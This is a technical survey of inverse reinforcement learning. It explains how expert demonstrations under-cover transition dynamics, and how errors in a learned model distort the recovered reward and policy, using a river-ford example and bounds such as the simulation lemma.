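# Model-based and model-free inverse reinforcement learning: what expert data leaves out and what interaction costs

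## Learning from demonstrations, with and without a model of the environment

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that explains the recorded behaviour of an expert, meaning a person or program that already does a task well. A reward function gives a score to each step of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and looks for behaviour that earns the highest total score. People usually want the reward function so that they can build a program that performs as well as the expert. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications including helicopter aerobatics, predicting taxi routes and robots that avoid pedestrians.

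Most of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (where the car is, how fast it is going, where the other cars are) and a set of actions (steer, brake). Taking action a in state s leads to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s,a) scores each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is reduced to about 37 per cent of its original size. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is its discounted sum of rewards, r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the expert's states and actions, without the rewards.

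Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), asked which rewards make an observed policy optimal. Many do, including the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling a reward, for instance, never changes the best policy. But Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two rewards can fit the demonstrations equally well and yet make different actions optimal in states the expert never entered. More demonstrations of the same kind do not resolve the ambiguity, since even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. For experts who randomise somewhat between actions, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that it helps to observe behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or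 in sufficiently different environments.

### Why want a reward at all

One reason to learn a reward from demonstrations is that people find rewards hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes and distance to pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng can both drive, but they doubted that they could weight these correctly. They also call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi explain why it transfers. If the road becomes more slippery, the transition probabilities P change and the old policy may be useless, but the reward still describes what the driver wants, and a planner can use it to work out a new policy.

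Abbeel and Ng show that a learner can nearly match the expert's return without identifying the expert's reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = w·φ, where φ might record whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. If μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π, then the expected return is w·μ(π). When the learner's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, the two returns differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length 1 or less, including the expert's true weights. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly picks the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, solves for the best policy under those weights, and stops once the margin falls below ε.

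This is reassuring for anyone who wants to match the expert in the same environment, but the recovered reward may be wrong, so there is no guarantee that it will work in a new one. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, go further and ask why one should learn a reward at all if the goal is only to act like the expert.

### The reference method: maximum causal entropy

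The most widely used formulation is maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which goes back to work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues. It models the expert as maximising return plus a bonus for randomness (entropy) in the choice of action. Human experts make mistakes, and the bonus makes these improbable rather than impossible under the model, so one poor demonstration does not rule out every sensible reward. The bonus also breaks the tie between rewards, because the method selects the most random of the policies that match the expert's feature totals. This choice requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data.

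For a given reward, three equations describe the expert's behaviour:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there, and V(s) is the value of being in s. Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with an ordinary maximum would give the textbook equations for an optimal policy. The softer version spreads probability over the actions, giving more to those with higher Q. If one of two actions has a Q one unit higher than the other, the expert takes it 73 per cent of the time, and if the gap is four units, 98 per cent of the time.

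The first equation includes the transition probabilities P in its sum over next states. An action's value depends on where it leads, so computing Q requires P or some substitute for it.

The average over next states also has to be in the right place. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008), the earlier version of the method, gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. This agrees with the equations above when actions have certain outcomes, but goes wrong when outcomes are random. Gleave and Toyer give an example in which an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step path, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise lands in a state worth −100. Multiplying in the transition probabilities treats the agent as if it could choose the lucky outcome in exchange for a reduction of log 2 in return.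 With enough discounting, the model then predicts that a competent expert will take the shortcut. The newer version corrects this by counting only the randomness of the agent's own choices, given what it knows when it makes them, which is why its name includes the word "causal".

The equations give the policy for one candidate reward. To improve the candidate, the learner compares feature totals:

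θ ← θ + α (expert's feature totals − policy's feature totals)

Here θ holds the reward weights and α is a step size. If the expert keeps a safe distance more often than the current policy does, the weight on safe distance goes up. The expert's totals come from the demonstrations, but computing the policy's totals requires running the new policy forward through P, so this step uses the transition probabilities a second time.

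Each such step changes the reward, so the old Q and V no longer satisfy the equations and the learner has to solve them again. This is the inner loop. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions, which makes 65,536 values of Q. The three equations are usually solved by applying them repeatedly until the values settle, and each sweep is only guaranteed to shrink the remaining error by a factor of γ. With γ = 0.99, cutting the error to a hundredth can take about 460 sweeps for one small step of the reward. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, note that starting from the previous solution saves some of this work. In a large environment where the inner loop is itself a full run of reinforcement learning, Gleave and Toyer call the amount of computation extreme.

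### Occupancy measures

Much of the later literature describes the same problem in terms of where a policy goes. The occupancy measure of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

The expected return is then the sum of ρ(s,a) r(s,a) over all pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same return under any reward. Dividing ρ(s,a) by its sum over actions in state s recovers π(a|s), so no other policy has that occupancy measure. P determines which occupancy measures are possible, because the visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted flow into it.

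Ho and Ermon showed that if maximum causal entropy learning can choose any reward function, with no penalty on complicated ones, then finding the reward and optimising a policy for it yields exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The reward values act as Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match. They add that exact matching is useless in practice, because a finite set of demonstrations from a large environment leaves most state-action pairs with a count of zero, and a learner that matched those counts would have to avoid every pair missing from the demonstrations.

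### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

Behavioural cloning is a much simpler way to use demonstrations, with no reward function or inner loop. It fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning, treating each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct output. It needs no transition probabilities, and the learner takes no steps in the environment.

The weakness of behavioural cloning is that a policy's mistakes change which states it reaches next. A cloned driver that drifts towards the verge gets a view of the road that is in no recording, because the expert never drifted. Its next action is less reliable, so it may drift further, a problem known as compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. If a policy errs with probability ε on the states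 that the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. In some problems the extra cost does grow this fast. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the policy makes an expected 0.1 mistakes along the expert's path, but its extra cost can reach 10 when it drives itself.

The bound does not show how bad the problem usually is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's grows only linearly with the length of the task if the expert is deterministic, the policy uses the same parameters at every time step, and training uses the logarithmic loss. Simchowitz and colleagues prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that with continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the error can grow exponentially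 with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations do not help. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), milder results like Foster's do not carry over to continuous control because they need an infeasibly exact estimate of the expert's policy. Still, when Foster and colleagues cloned an expert controlling a simulated two-legged walker, also with continuous actions, the performance gap did not grow with the length of the run once they had scaled the reward for length. Exponential growth is possible, but it probably does not occur on a typical benchmark.

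### Where the transition probabilities come from

A method that learns a policy through a reward needs a way to account for the effect of P. In a board game or gridworld, the designer can write P down, and the early algorithms assumed that P was known. Otherwise, the learner can estimate P from data and plan as though the estimate were the real environment. It can also act in the environment without estimating P and replace the sum in the first equation with averages over the states it actually reaches.

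Here "model-based" describes methods that plan or train in a transition model, whether it was supplied or the learner estimated it. "Model-free" describes methods that improve a policy from experience without learning a transition model. That experience may come from a simulator, as long as the learner only runs it and does not inspect its internal workings. Herman and colleagues make roughly the same distinction. Behavioural cloning is neither, since it has no model and gathers no experience.

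Other authors use "model-based" and "model-free" differently. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call behavioural cloning "model-free" and all inverse reinforcement learning "model-based", including adversarial methods. Sometimes authors even classify the same algorithm differently. Guided cost learning updates its policy a little after each change of reward and reweights the sampled trajectories to correct for the unfinished optimisation. Gleave and Toyer classify it as "dynamics-free" because it needs no known model of the world. Ho and Ermon observe that its original form depends on fitting simple linear dynamics as it runs, which makes it model-based in the sense used earlier.

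### Three costs

A claim that one of these methods is "data-efficient" is unclear unless it specifies whether the data are expert demonstrations or the learner's own interaction with the environment. The number of demonstrations, N, determines how much of the expert's time is needed. Interaction is measured in steps or episodes, with K denoting the number of episodes. On a physical robot, it causes wear, requires supervision and is sometimes dangerous. The methods also require computation, most of it in the inner loop.

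Methods differ mainly in how many demonstrations, how much interaction with the environment and how much computation they need. Behavioural cloning needs no interaction and little computation, but may need many demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also needs no interaction if P is given. Its guarantee holds with (2k/(ε(1−γ))²) log(2k/δ) demonstrations, where k is the number of features, ε the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance of failure. This number doesn't depend on the number of states, so a bigger environment with the same features requires no more demonstrations. However, the algorithm needs more computation, because it has to find an optimal policy for a new reward in every round. Adversarial imitation trains a policy against a classifier that separates its behaviour from the expert's. It needs few demonstrations, but Ho and Ermon found that it took about as much interaction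 as learning the task from the true reward.

Estimating P from the demonstrations requires no interaction with the environment and no designer who knows the physics. However, Abbeel and Ng's figure for N no longer applies, because it assumed that P was correct. The demonstrations must now be sufficient to infer both what the expert wants and how the environment responds to every action, including actions the expert had good reason to avoid. Because the expert chooses the actions, demonstrations cover states and actions unevenly, a problem called coverage bias. As a result, a set of demonstrations that is ample for estimating the expert's feature totals can be far too small for estimating P.

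## Why demonstrations teach a transition model little about most states

The simplest transition model is a table of counts. For each state s and action a, the learner looks up every time the expert took a in s and calculates what fraction led to each next state. The error in these fractions shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the expert took a in s, so the model's accuracy for each pair depends on how often the expert
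 tried it. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound on how far a policy learned from recorded data can fall short of the expert, and that bound includes the same 1/√n for each pair.

### How fast the sightings run out

The expected number of sightings of (s,a) in N demonstrations is N times the expert's average number of visits to the pair per run. Apart from discounting, that average is the expert's occupancy measure, so under the maximum causal entropy model

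expected sightings of (s,a) = N × (visits to s per run) × exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

An action whose Q is lower than the best action's by Δ appears in the demonstrations exp(−Δ) times as often. For Δ = 3 that is 5 per cent as often, and for Δ = 10 about one time in 22,000. Estimating the worse action's outcome as accurately as the best one's therefore takes about exp(Δ) times as many demonstrations. States that the expert can reach only through several poor actions are rarer still, since the probabilities multiply. If the expert never makes a mistake, even an unlimited number of demonstrations will contain no inferior actions.

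Suppose a traveller reaches a fork in front of a river and can either take the road round by a bridge, which has value Q = 10, or wade across at a ford. With probability 0.2, wading gets the traveller across to a state worth 12. Otherwise, the current leaves them in a state worth 2. Ignoring discounting and any reward for the step itself, wading has value Q = 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.

The expert takes the ford with probability 1/(1 + e⁶), or about once in 400 trips. If each demonstration passes the fork once, 100 demonstrations have a 78 per cent chance of containing no crossing, and the learner needs about 1,210 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The ford's true success rate is 20 per cent, but a table of counts based on a single crossing would put it at either 0 or 100 per cent. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 16 crossings, which the expert makes in about 6,500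 trips.

If the data contain no crossing, the table's row for the ford is empty and has to be filled some other way. Suppose walking forward on the road went as planned nine times out of ten, and the model applies the same rate to the ford. The ford's expected value is then 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 2 = 11, which is higher than the road's, so a planner using this model will route the traveller through the ford.

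No recorded transition contradicts the figure of 0.9. The expert's choices are some evidence against it, because an expert facing a ford worth 11 would have taken it 73 per cent of the time. Herman and colleagues use such evidence by estimating the reward and the transitions together. But the evidence is ambiguous when the reward is also unknown, since the expert might avoid a perfectly safe ford because it leads somewhere the expert dislikes.

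### High value, not high reward

Herman (2020), in *Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems*, says that the expert's policy biases the data towards states with high expected cumulative reward, or high value. These states need not have high immediate reward. If a task takes 100 steps and gives a reward only on the last one, the expert passes through 99 states with no immediate reward, and the demonstrations cover all of them well. A state with a large immediate reward may be missing from the data if it leads into a trap.

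Even a high-value state rarely appears in demonstrations if it lies off the expert's usual route. The best state in the river-crossing example is the far bank, worth 12, but it appears in only about one demonstration in 2,000 because the ford is the only way to reach it.

### Missing states and missing actions

Demonstrations can leave out a state, or an action in a state that the expert visits often. The state worth 2, where the current leaves an unlucky traveller, is absent from 100 demonstrations with probability 0.82. The fork appears in every demonstration, and only the choice of the ford is missing. A missing action is probably harder to notice than a missing state, because a learner can detect that it has reached an unfamiliar state, but the fork looks familiar.

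Herman gives a minimal example with two states. In state 1 the expert can choose action a or b, and in state 2 the only action is c, which keeps the expert there. In two short demonstrations, the expert chooses a three times in state 1, staying there once and moving to state 2 twice. These demonstrations cover both states and give an estimate of 2/3 for the probability that a leads to state 2, but they contain no data on b. The expert may have avoided b because state 2 is rewarding and b leads there less often than a, or because state 1 is rewarding and b leads to state 2 more often than a. The demonstrations fit both explanations equally well, although Herman reports that most people in an informal survey chose the first.

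He also describes a household robot that moves slowly on carpet. Its owner knows this and demonstrates a route to the couch that goes around the carpet. If the robot models its speed as the same across the whole floor, it will find no reason for the detour and infer that the owner likes it to drive close to the walls.

Herman and colleagues credit Ramachandran and Amir with pointing out in 2007 that inverse reinforcement learning may be working with a wrong transition model, and add that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied by 2016 how robust the methods were to this error. They write that demonstrations show only "desired behavior in desired states", which covers both kinds of gap.

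Neural networks have a further way of going wrong that a table of counts does not. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, start from the fact that an expert's recordings follow the distribution

P^π(s′|s) = Σₐ P(s′|s,a) π(a|s)

in which the expert's policy has averaged out the action. Where the expert nearly always does the same thing, a network can predict the next state well from s alone and learn to ignore a. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a simple version of this. If every situation x in the data comes with a single action π(x), then for any predictor f(x,a) there is another, h(x) = f(x,π(x)), which never looks at the action and fits the data exactly as well. The training error gives no reason to prefer f. They are careful to add that a trained network need not end up at h, because it may carry over what it has learned from related situations.

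Trained networks do seem to drift towards ignoring the action. Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, swapped in other actions and found that the prediction changed less in regions where the goal most constrained the expert's behaviour. In one of their tasks, Push-T, the expert pushes a block to a target, so when far from the block it almost always heads towards it. A model trained on these recordings failed when the task was to avoid the block, although this needed only ordinary movement in the plane. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, describe the same fault in a model trained on a large collection of simulated control tasks. The predicted video looks plausible but scarcely responds to the action, which they attribute to sparse data coverage. On the four tasks they mapped, the model's errors cluster at the edges of the region the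 data cover.

Not every purpose requires full coverage, though. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that reward estimation depends on the model's average error over the state-action pairs the expert visits, weighted by how often it visits them, so errors at the ford hardly count. But this guarantee covers only how well the learned reward explains the expert's recorded actions. A planner that later searches for the best policy in the same model compares the ford with the road even if the expert never used the ford. The guarantee also requires a minimum number of samples for every pair the expert visits with nonzero probability, which for a soft-optimal expert includes every available action in every state it reaches.

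### Narrow data against mixed data

How much this matters in practice depends on what else is in the data. Nam and colleagues cite D4RL, a 2020 collection of datasets for reinforcement learning from fixed recordings, as evidence that the composition of a dataset strongly affects how much a learner can improve its policy.

The broadest recent comparison is by Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. They used DreamerV3, which trains its policy entirely inside a learned transition model, on 31 simulated tasks. One agent learned by acting in the environment. A second agent, trained from scratch on only the complete record of the first agent's experience, often did worse. The second agent did worse still when it trained on only the later half of the record, which Chen and colleagues treat as expert data, and its model made larger errors in the states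 that the agent went on to visit.

This "expert" was an agent still in training, so its record is probably more varied than a fixed expert's demonstrations, and the shortfall with real demonstrations could be larger. The transition model does not explain all of the shortfall, because some of it remained when the second agent trained inside the first agent's own model. These agents also had access to recorded rewards, which a learner in inverse reinforcement learning lacks.

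*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) isolates the model better. It compares the same model trained on two datasets, each containing the same 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 runs by a robot policy. In one dataset the runs came from an early version of the policy, which still behaved in varied ways, and in the other they came from the final version. The model trained on the more varied runs predicted better on both tasks, whether one, two or three steps ahead. The test episodes came from policies at many stages of training, which favored the model with broader data, but a planner that tries unfamiliar actions also needs a model that predicts well across a broad range of behavior.

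The damage depends heavily on the physics of the task. Nam and colleagues gave some of their models the true positions of objects instead of images, to rule out vision errors, and then changed the goal. When the new task involved only free movement, planning worked as well as before or better. When it involved contact with objects, prediction errors grew, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and planning got worse. Free movement works much the same everywhere, so a model can generalise safely between places, but the result of pushing a block depends on exactly where and how the robot touches it. The ford resembles a contact task because wading follows different rules from walking on a road.

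Robot models trained mostly on successes also tend to predict success. In one *MiraBench* (2026) case, a video model shows a robot lifting a milk carton in an episode where the real lift failed. Xu and colleagues measured this tendency on 484 action sequences that had failed when they ran them, all from one suite of the LIBERO robot benchmark. A released model, fine-tuned further on the official data, rated 80 per cent of them as likely successes. On three other suites the figures were 64, 54 and 2.5 per cent. The 2.5 per cent doesn't show that the model recognised failure, because on that suite it also rated 99 per cent of the successful sequences as failures. On all four suites it separated success from failure about as well as chance. The official data already included some failures, and training on them more often barely helped.

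*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) provides some evidence to the contrary. Its world model, *Prophet*, was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, yet it produces realistic failures, such as missed grasps after a small change in the actions. The model may have learned these failures from other data it saw before fine-tuning. The examples also don't show how often the predicted failures match real ones.

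When expert data are too narrow, random behaviour is not an adequate substitute. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) notes that a model trained on a deterministic expert at Atari games typically collapses once the player strays slightly from the expert's path. It also notes that random players never reach the later stages of games such as Frostbite. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) gives similar examples of both problems. In a gridworld with lava, recordings of only successful runs may never show what happens when an agent steps in the lava. In Minesweeper, a random player hits plenty of mines, but on the medium and hard boards it did not win one game in 50. Chen and colleagues found that data from an agent rewarded for exploring helped offline learners on many tasks but did badly on hard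 ones. On one of the hard tasks, which used a running four-legged robot, a mix of exploration and task reward did better than either alone.

Failed runs can help a transition model even when imitating them is harmful. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) added 8,000 failed, noisy runs to the Push-T data. The success rate of behavioural cloning fell from 15.1 to 13.6 per cent because it copied the failures. The average success rate of a policy trained inside a transition model rose from 17.3 to 18.5 per cent. That gain is within the error bars, so the safest reading is that the failures did not harm the model-based method.

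### Perturbing the expert while recording

The most direct remedy is to broaden the expert's recordings. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstration. The expert chooses an action, the robot carries out a disturbed version of it and drifts a little off course, and the expert has to bring it back. The recordings then include states just off the usual route and actions the expert would not have chosen.

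DART sets the noise level to imitate the mistakes of the policy being trained. According to *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), the mismatch between the learned policy's runs of T steps and the disturbed expert's runs is at most T√(KL/2), where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. DART looks for the noise level that makes this bound small, which amounts to choosing the noise under which the learned policy's actions would be most likely. It readjusts the noise during data collection without having to put the half-trained policy in control.

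On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, DART's noise lowered the expert's total reward by only 5 per cent. DAgger, an alternative in which the learner acts and the expert supplies corrections, ran policies that earned 80 per cent less than the expert. When human supervisors taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART improved on behavioural cloning by 62 per cent on average.

Later theory explains why this crude method works. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that if half the runs are noisy and half are clean, the cloned policy's error no longer grows exponentially with the length of the task. The noise can be the same in every direction and needs no adjustment between rounds, because noise pushes the system furthest in the directions where it amplifies small errors most. The clean runs are necessary because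 noise shifts the average path, and a policy trained only on noisy runs can keep the resulting error however many runs there are. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and a smooth expert that recovers from small disturbances, and the paper expresses doubt that uniform noise suits highly dexterous robots.

The results above concern cloning the expert's policy, where the correct label is the action the expert intended. In the theory paper's simulations, training on the disturbed action instead was catastrophic. A transition model, however, needs the action the robot carried out as its input, because that action produced the next state. Fitting the model to the intended actions would make the injected noise look like randomness in the environment, so it is worth recording both actions. The clean runs are also useful for inverse reinforcement learning, because feature totals from noisy runs would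 misrepresent what the expert wants.

Small disturbances also explore only the states near the route. Noise on the steering provides data about the verge, but not about the ford. To produce crossings, the noise has to change the expert's choice at the fork. Suppose a coin toss replaces that choice on one trip in ten. The ford's share of trips rises from 0.25 to 5.2 per cent, and the number of demonstrations needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a crossing falls from 1,210 to 56. The average value of a trip, about 10, falls by only 0.3. But four out of five crossings fail, and few people would agree to the coin toss if failure wrecked the robot instead of leading to a state worth 2.

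Xu and colleagues apply the disturbance more deliberately, after the demonstration has been recorded. They keep a successful demonstration's actions up to a chosen moment and alter the rest at several levels of severity, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. They run each altered version in simulation or on the robot and fine-tune the model on the results. In their main LIBERO experiment, this cut the share of failures rated as likely successes from 80 to 30 per cent, and to 38 per cent on average over four training runs. False alarms on successful sequences rose from 31 to 38 per cent. With 140 failures of each kind, the model learned to tell success from failure much better from altered demonstrations than from fresh failures by the robot's own policy, perhaps because altered demonstrations show two outcomes from the same starting point. However, the robot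 did not become better at its tasks, and each altered sequence has to be run, so wider coverage requires more interaction.

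## How errors in the transition model spoil the reward and the policy

How much an error in the transition model harms a policy depends on how often the policy reaches the states and actions where the model is wrong, and on how much later rewards depend on the next state. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration, expresses this as a bound on the gap between a policy's value in the model and its value in the real environment.

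### The simulation lemma

The lemma measures the model's error at each state-action pair by total variation distance, the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. At the ford in the river-crossing example, the traveller's chance of getting across is 0.9 in the model but 0.2 in reality, so the distance is 0.7.

Take one policy π and a reward between 0 and Rmax. Write P̂ for the model, V for the policy's value in the real environment and V̂ for its value in the model. The immediate rewards are the same in both and cancel, which leaves

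V̂(s) − V(s) = γ Σₐ π(a|s) [ Σₛ′ (P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)) V̂(s′) + Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) (V̂(s′) − V(s′)) ]

The first sum inside the brackets is the error the model makes at this step. The second is the same gap one step later, at the states the policy really reaches. Substituting the equation into itself again and again collects the one-step errors of the whole run, each weighted by the policy's occupancy measure ρ:

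value gap at the start = γ Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s,a) Σₛ′ (P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)) V̂(s′)

No value lies below 0 or above Rmax/(1−γ), so misplacing a share d of the probability changes the expected next value by at most d × Rmax/(1−γ). The entries of ρ sum to 1/(1−γ). Together these give

|value gap| ≤ γRmax/(1−γ)² × average total variation distance over the pairs π visits

One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the number of steps on which the model can be wrong, and the other from the future reward that each mistake can affect. If γ = 0.99, Rmax = 1 and the model misplaces 0.001 of its probability on average, the bound on the error in a policy's estimated value is 9.9, about a tenth of the maximum possible return of 100.

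The simulation lemma's usual bound is somewhat loose. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) point out that the usual proof keeps adding misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100 per cent. They treat the error as extra discounting, with a probability d at each step that the run leaves its true course for good. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of at most d everywhere, the gap in value is then at most 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−d)), and they construct a pair of environments that reaches this bound. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.001, the new bound is 9.0 and the old one is 9.9, a small difference. At d = 0.02, the new bound is 66, while the old one is 198, which exceeds the maximum possible return of 100.

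### Whose visits count

The lemma averages the model's errors over the visits of the policy being evaluated, so if that policy is the learner's, the relevant errors are those where the learner visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that uses the learner's visits inside the model, with a constant twice as large.

Testing the model on held-out demonstrations measures its average error over the routes the expert chose, which can be far smaller than its error on the routes a learner takes. Suppose the model is perfect on the road and wrong by 0.7 at the ford. The expert takes the ford about once in 400 trips, so the average error at the fork would be only 0.0017, however many held-out demonstrations were used. For a learner that always takes the ford, the average error would be 0.7, about 400 times as large.

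Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make the same criticism of predictive accuracy in general, because a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

### The planner picks out favourable errors

At the river, the planner chooses the ford because the transition model predicts an average reward of 11, but the actual average is 4. The prediction is 7 too high because the model assigns 0.7 too much probability to the better outcome, whose reward is 10 higher than the other's. The road gives a reward of 10, so taking the ford yields 6 less per trip.

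A planner chooses the option with the highest predicted value, so it favours options whose values are overestimated, even when the prediction errors average zero. If ten untried fords are each truly worth 4, and their predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, the highest prediction will average about 10.2, which is more than the value of the road. The overestimate grows with more options or a more thorough search through them.

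*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this fault from search failure, where the planner misses a plan that the model ranks highly and that would have worked. Better search fixes search failure, but it probably doesn't help when the model overrates a plan, and it may find more overrated plans.

According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a model almost always ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. Suppose the available policies include all the small variations on some policy. Then, leaving aside cases in which every policy has the same value, a model either orders the policies exactly as the real environment does or reverses at least one pair. This remains true among nearly optimal policies. But in this theorem a reversal counts however small it is, so the result is little guide to how much these reversals matter.

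The paper's second result is more useful because it limits the size of the reversals. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a worst-case total variation error of δ, no reversal exceeds ε on both sides as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is below √(ε/δ). The exact formula allows a slightly longer horizon, about 33 steps (γ of about 0.97) when δ = 0.001 and ε = 1, the maximum reward for one step. But δ is the largest error at any state-action pair, so a single pair with an error of 0.7, like the ford, cuts the safe horizon to about two steps.

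In inverse reinforcement learning, the planner has many chances to find such a pair because the inner loop plans again for every candidate reward. The reward update then depends on what the planner found.

### The reward absorbs the error

When the ford's value in the model is 11, the predicted expert wades 73 per cent of the time, while the demonstrations show almost no wading. The reward update therefore lowers the weight on water until the ford's value falls to 4, where the predicted share of crossings matches the expert's one in 400. This takes a penalty of 7 on water, although the true reward for stepping into water is zero.

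The same calculation works for any model. Keep the true values V, and set

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ (P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)) V(s′)

With this reward, the wrong model yields exactly the true Q, and so exactly the expert's policy. The demonstrated actions are as likely as under the true reward and the true model, so the fit gives no warning. (At the ford the sum is 4 − 11 = −7, ignoring discounting.)

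If the agent plans with the same model in the same place, the errors in the model and the reward cancel, and it takes the road. They no longer cancel when the reward is used somewhere else, which is a main reason for learning a reward. In a shallow stream where wading always succeeds, with rewards still at 12 for the far bank and 10 for the road, the expert would wade 88 per cent of the time. An agent with the invented penalty values wading at 5 and wades less than 1 per cent of the time. Correcting the model at the original ford doesn't remove the penalty either, so the agent then counts the danger twice, once in the model and once in the reward.

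The expert can also have a mistaken model of the dynamics. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) studied users who demonstrated poorly because they misunderstood how the system responded to their actions. Maximum causal entropy learning could not recover their rewards under the assumption that they understood the real dynamics, but it learned accurate rewards when given an estimate of the users' beliefs about the dynamics.

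### How far off the reward can be

By the formula for r̂, a small error in P̂ needs only a small correction to the reward, but many other rewards fit the same behaviour, and the learner may return one of them instead. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that with any error in the assumed transitions, however small, the learner has no guarantee of a reward close to the true one. They measure the distance between rewards from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart, and no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible.

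This can happen at the ford if rewards may depend on where the traveller lands. Suppose the model is now nearly right, predicting a 21 per cent chance of success when the true chance is 20 per cent. Add 79k to the reward for reaching the far bank and subtract 21k when the crossing fails. These changes average to zero in the model but to −k in the real river, and no demonstration can rule them out, however large k is.

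This theorem describes the worst case, and a sensible learner would not choose k = 1,000,000. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of allowed rewards may avoid the problem, provided the true reward stays in the set. Most methods include a preference for simple or small rewards for convenience, but that preference probably also does much to prevent the problem.

Newer bounds give more detail about what is needed to determine the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) splits the error in the recovered reward into an error in estimating Q and an error in estimating the expert's policy. The bound multiplies the policy error by 1/(1−γ) and by coverage coefficients, which compare the demonstrations with the visits of a reference policy used to resolve the reward's ambiguity. A reference policy that chose road and ford equally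 often would take the ford about 200 times as often as the expert does, so the demonstrations would give weak estimates for the ford, where accuracy matters.

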